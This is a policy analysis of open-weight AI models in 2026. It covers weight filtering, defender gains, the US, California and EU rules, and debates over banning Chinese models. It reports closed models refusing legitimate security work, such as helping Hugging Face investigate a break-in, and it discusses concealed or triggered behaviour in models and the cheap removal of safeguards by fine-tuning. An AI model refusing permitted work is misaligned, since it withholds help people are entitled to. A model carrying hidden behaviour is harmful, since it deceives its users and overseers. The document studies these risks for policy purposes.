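O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering also does not stop a model from using the missing material when it appears in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. They therefore recommend filtering as one layer of protection among several. Their models were small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from general biology. The tests measured knowledge related to biological weapons, which is easier to test than the ability to make them.

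Filtering is probably harder for hacking, because the skills overlap so much with ordinary programming. A developer that wants to sell a good programming model cannot remove much of what an attacker needs. Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Ament and colleagues wrote shortly before the weights came out that early benchmark results suggested the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at hacking.

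Other defences do not depend on the model. Spam filters catch a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, and social media companies can remove fake sexual images whichever program made them. These measures work against every copy of every model, including fine-tuned copies.

### What defenders gain, and whether a lag gives them time

Open-weight models also help the people who protect computer systems. Closed models sometimes refuse legitimate security work because it looks like an attack. For example, when Hugging Face investigated a break-in, American models declined to help, according to Axios, so the company used GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues, though critical of GLM-5.3, agree that its abilities can also help defenders.

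Defenders have to do more work to benefit, however, because a company cannot let an unreliable tool change its live systems, while an attacker can accept one that fails nine times out of ten. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking AI favours attackers, at least in the short term. Martin reports that David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects the same because automated defences are not yet mature.

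Closed developers can give defenders access to a model first. From April 2026, organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after the project began, which is in line with AISI's estimate that open models lag closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. The argument for this approach is that defenders can use the lag to find and repair flaws before everyone has a model that can exploit them.

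The argument is sound for flaws that defenders find and fix in that time. But the Firefox study found that attackers can also use any published fix to work out where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to turn a fix into an attack. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, so users may wait nearly seven days for a fix published just after an update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster.

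The head start also goes mainly to organisations that a closed developer has approved. A small hospital or local council is unlikely to be among them, and may take months to install an available update. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He reads it as an admission that governments can no longer confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users, and agrees that organisations should prepare for attackers who have those abilities.

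A lag of a few months helps much less in biology because, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei pointed out, vaccines are slow to develop. If an open-weight model ever gave serious help with a biological weapon, and a closed model had gained the same ability six months earlier, those six months would probably not have been enough time to prepare.

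## How governments treat published weights

A regulator can order a company to fix a faulty online service or switch it off. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reports that the administration cited security concerns. The order worked because Anthropic had never published the models' weights.

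The same order would do little about a model people have already downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, cites a finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. A government could forbid companies to use GLM-5.3, but it could not recall the copies. Rules for published weights must therefore apply to the developer before release, or to the companies that host and use the model afterwards.

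### US federal policy in 2024 and 2025

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study models with widely available weights. In its July 2024 report, NTIA assessed the marginal risk of these models and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to restrict future models. The report required nothing of developers. Zhang notes that government bodies have recognised limits on publishing frontier weights as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that no clear procedure exists for deciding when to impose them.

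In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered model weights for the first time. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule exempted published weights, just as US export law generally exempts publicly available information. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one.

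These exemptions avoided restricting a model's weights when better ones were free to download. But they also meant that a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil, but not to publish them for anyone to download. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

Trump's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, promoted open models. The administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers, proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and universities, and told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to examine Chinese models. The plan is a statement of policy and places no duties on anyone who publishes weights.

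### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places duties on developers that publish weights. It applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All covered developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

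California's law counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it, so open-weight models get no exemption. Most of the law's requirements apply at or before release, so they suit these models fairly well. Reporting incidents is harder, because a developer whose model has been downloaded will probably learn of an attack from the news. The state cannot use the law to block a release.

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold probably leaves out most open-weight models. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, less than half the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach it only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Meta used for Llama.

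### The EU AI Act's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but still needs the copyright policy and the data summary.

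The exemption requires a permissive licence. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a licence that bans commercial use or limits the number of users does not qualify. Llama's 700-million-user clause therefore rules out the exemption, and the revenue limits for Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 presumably do too. The Act requires less information about training data than the Open Source Initiative does, so a model can qualify for the exemption without meeting the Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

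The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. A model can cause such harm whatever its licence. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, which may be before training ends. In the preamble, lawmakers call this early notice especially valuable for open-source models, because the rules may be harder to enforce after release. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, but a company that has published the weights can take down only its own copies.

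According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, recognises that developers cannot easily monitor published models. It encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. Mistral committed to the code, while Meta refused to sign it.

### Applying the threshold to Llama and DeepSeek

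| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Estimated training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compared with the threshold | 3.8 times as much | One third |
| Presumed systemic risk | Yes | No |
| Licence qualifies for the exemption | No | Probably not at first; yes for the March 2025 version under MIT |

The Meta and DeepSeek models both came out before the rules applied, so the two companies have until August 2027 to comply. Meta would then have heavier duties than DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's model was at least as good.

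DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 also stays well below the threshold, because its extra training took only about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's. Under the presumption, R1 therefore counts almost the same as V3, the much weaker model it came from.

A company above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test scores or number of users. The largest Chinese models are probably above the threshold by now. Kimi K3 would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after training on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

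The rules have a larger gap for people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for V3 would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Removing safeguards takes far less compute. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. At $2 an hour, $5,000 pays for 2,500 hours on an H100 chip, or at most 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the V3 threshold. A person could therefore publish a version of V3 without its safeguards and have none of these duties.

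### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

None of these rules singles out models by country. The Trump administration considered doing so in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department discussed adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and drafted rules against their models under its powers to protect supply chains. Security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four plans.

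The idea returned after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries were among those who debated what to do. Their options included sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models.

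The Entity List probably would not cut off American access to a developer's models, although one of Axios' sources said it effectively would. The list mainly restricts what others may export to a company, and Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in when Z.ai was already on the list. Banning cloud companies from hosting the models would have had more effect, since few organisations can run the largest ones themselves.

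### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) correctly noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed at the time. Microsoft soon posted the letter with more names, and TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported OpenAI's signature the next day. By 3 August Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but not Anthropic.

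The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to fund shared datasets and testing tools, widen access to computing power, avoid "premature restrictions" and distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

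The companies do not mention China in the letter. The proposals were aimed at Chinese developers, but the companies defend open weights in general, so they do not answer the claim that a Chinese model might contain hidden behaviour. They could have supported American open-weight models and opposed Chinese ones without contradicting themselves.

OpenAI's position was unclear. The day before the letter, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared the government deciding which models companies may offer, since it had needed to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6. But the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors. OpenAI told the newspaper that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness.

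Anthropic denies ever having sought a ban. Both accounts may be true, because Anthropic openly supports chip controls and action against distillation, which would also restrict those competitors. Axios' anonymous source went further, saying that leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration ideas for banning open models every few months. The source did not name the companies.

### The security arguments for a ban

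The House committees made the fullest case for acting against Chinese models in their November 2026 report. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use these models, with documents from Airbnb, Anysphere (which makes the programming tool Cursor) and DoorDash (a food-delivery company that had signed the July letter).

The committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying the equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect AI models to be harder to remove, because developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They also warn that Chinese developers may raise prices or tighten licences once customers depend on their models.

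The comparison with network equipment is only partly convincing, because equipment needs parts and updates from its supplier, while a company that has downloaded a model under the MIT licence can keep running it whatever the developer does next. Dependence is a more serious problem for companies that want each new version, since the developer can change the licence between versions, as Moonshot did when it tightened its terms between K2 and K3.

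Hidden behaviour is a better reason to limit where people use Chinese models. The committees argue that ordinary tests may not detect when a model behaves differently in certain situations. Anyone with the weights can examine them, but no existing method can show that a large model has no concealed behaviour. This is a stronger argument for caution in government systems and power grids than for a ban on using a Chinese model to write advertising copy.

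The committees also cite misuse by attackers. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is a real harm of publishing weights, but a ban that applied to American companies would not have prevented it. Anthropic's Amodei made the same objection in July, writing that people who misuse models "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He also thought a ban would not address his main worry, that an authoritarian government could secretly train a powerful model for its army and police.

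A complete ban would also be difficult to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls it nearly impossible, because anyone can download the weights. Large companies would probably obey, since they have lawyers and auditors, but the people who most worry the government would be the most willing to ignore the ban.

### What the administration did

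By early August the White House had shelved the proposals and turned to making American models more competitive. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the US had added no developer to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October.

But the government had already adopted a narrower ban in late July, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that the department made the order public only on 19 October. The department's concerns included DeepSeek's servers in China and the risk that the Chinese authorities might access American data. China's foreign ministry accused the United States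 of stretching national security too far.

The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. The argument about Chinese servers does not apply to DeepSeek's weights running on an American computer, so it cannot justify the order's full scope. Agencies must also know which products contain DeepSeek's models, which the House committees consider hard to trace.

At the same time, the administration exempted open models from its main safety measure. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most advanced models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported the exemption after officials met technology companies on 4 August (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). A lobbyist told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen",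 since it depends on developers' cooperation (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). This explains why the government did not rely on the framework for Chinese models, but not why it also exempted American open-weight models. The framework therefore provides no early review of open models, even though these, unlike closed models, cannot be withdrawn after release.

In October, China proposed limits on exports of certain advanced AI models, according to Chan. If the limits cover published weights, they could stop Chinese developers from publishing their best models, regardless of US policy.

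### Testing modified versions before release

Governments can do so little after release that the more promising proposals apply before it. Özcan and colleagues recommend that developers publish a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable. Amodei wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks, with an exemption for weaker models. Tests of an open-weight model need to include versions that the testers have fine-tuned to be dangerous, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did.

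David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, called a testing agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that models would wait in long queues and that China would not adopt the same rules. Exempting weaker models would shorten the queues. His point about China is stronger, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. But Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they endanger it too.

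A testing law would also have to settle how much proof to require. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately well-funded state develop weapons of mass destruction. If regulators demanded proof of safety, they might never allow anyone to publish such a capable model. Blocking only models that tests had shown to be dangerous would be easier to defend in court and to apply consistently, but regulators would miss any dangers the testers had not found. That rule would therefore depend on good tests. The law would have to specify the budget and skills testers should assume an attacker has, and give testers much longer than the 14 working days OpenAI allowed for METR's recommendations on gpt-oss.

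### Staged access and duties for hosts

A law could also require developers to offer a model through an API for a fixed period before publishing its weights. Moonshot and Mistral already do this by choice, though they have waited only 11 to 23 days. During the API-only period, the developer can study how people use the model, outside testers can examine it, and software companies can fix flaws it finds in their products. If something goes wrong, the developer can still switch the model off.

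A month or two of API access before the weights are released would cost most developers little, since they could sell the model in the meantime. It would not reveal every risk, because attackers who know that the weights are coming can wait for them, and API users test a model with its safeguards in place. Even so, staged access is probably the easiest of these measures to adopt, because regulators would not have to decide in advance how dangerous a model is.

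Platforms are the last point where rules can reach many users at once. Hugging Face could check that a large model comes with test results before listing it, and label the source of modified versions. Companies that run models for customers could be required to watch for cyberattacks. No host blocked Epoch AI's researchers when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox.

Full liability for hosts, which the White House considered in 2025, would work much like a ban. A host cannot prove that a model contains no hidden behaviour, so many would stop offering Chinese models altogether. A duty to investigate signs of abuse is more reasonable, because a host can see its customers' requests. It would not catch abuse by someone who rents servers and installs the model there, because the servers' owner normally cannot see those requests.
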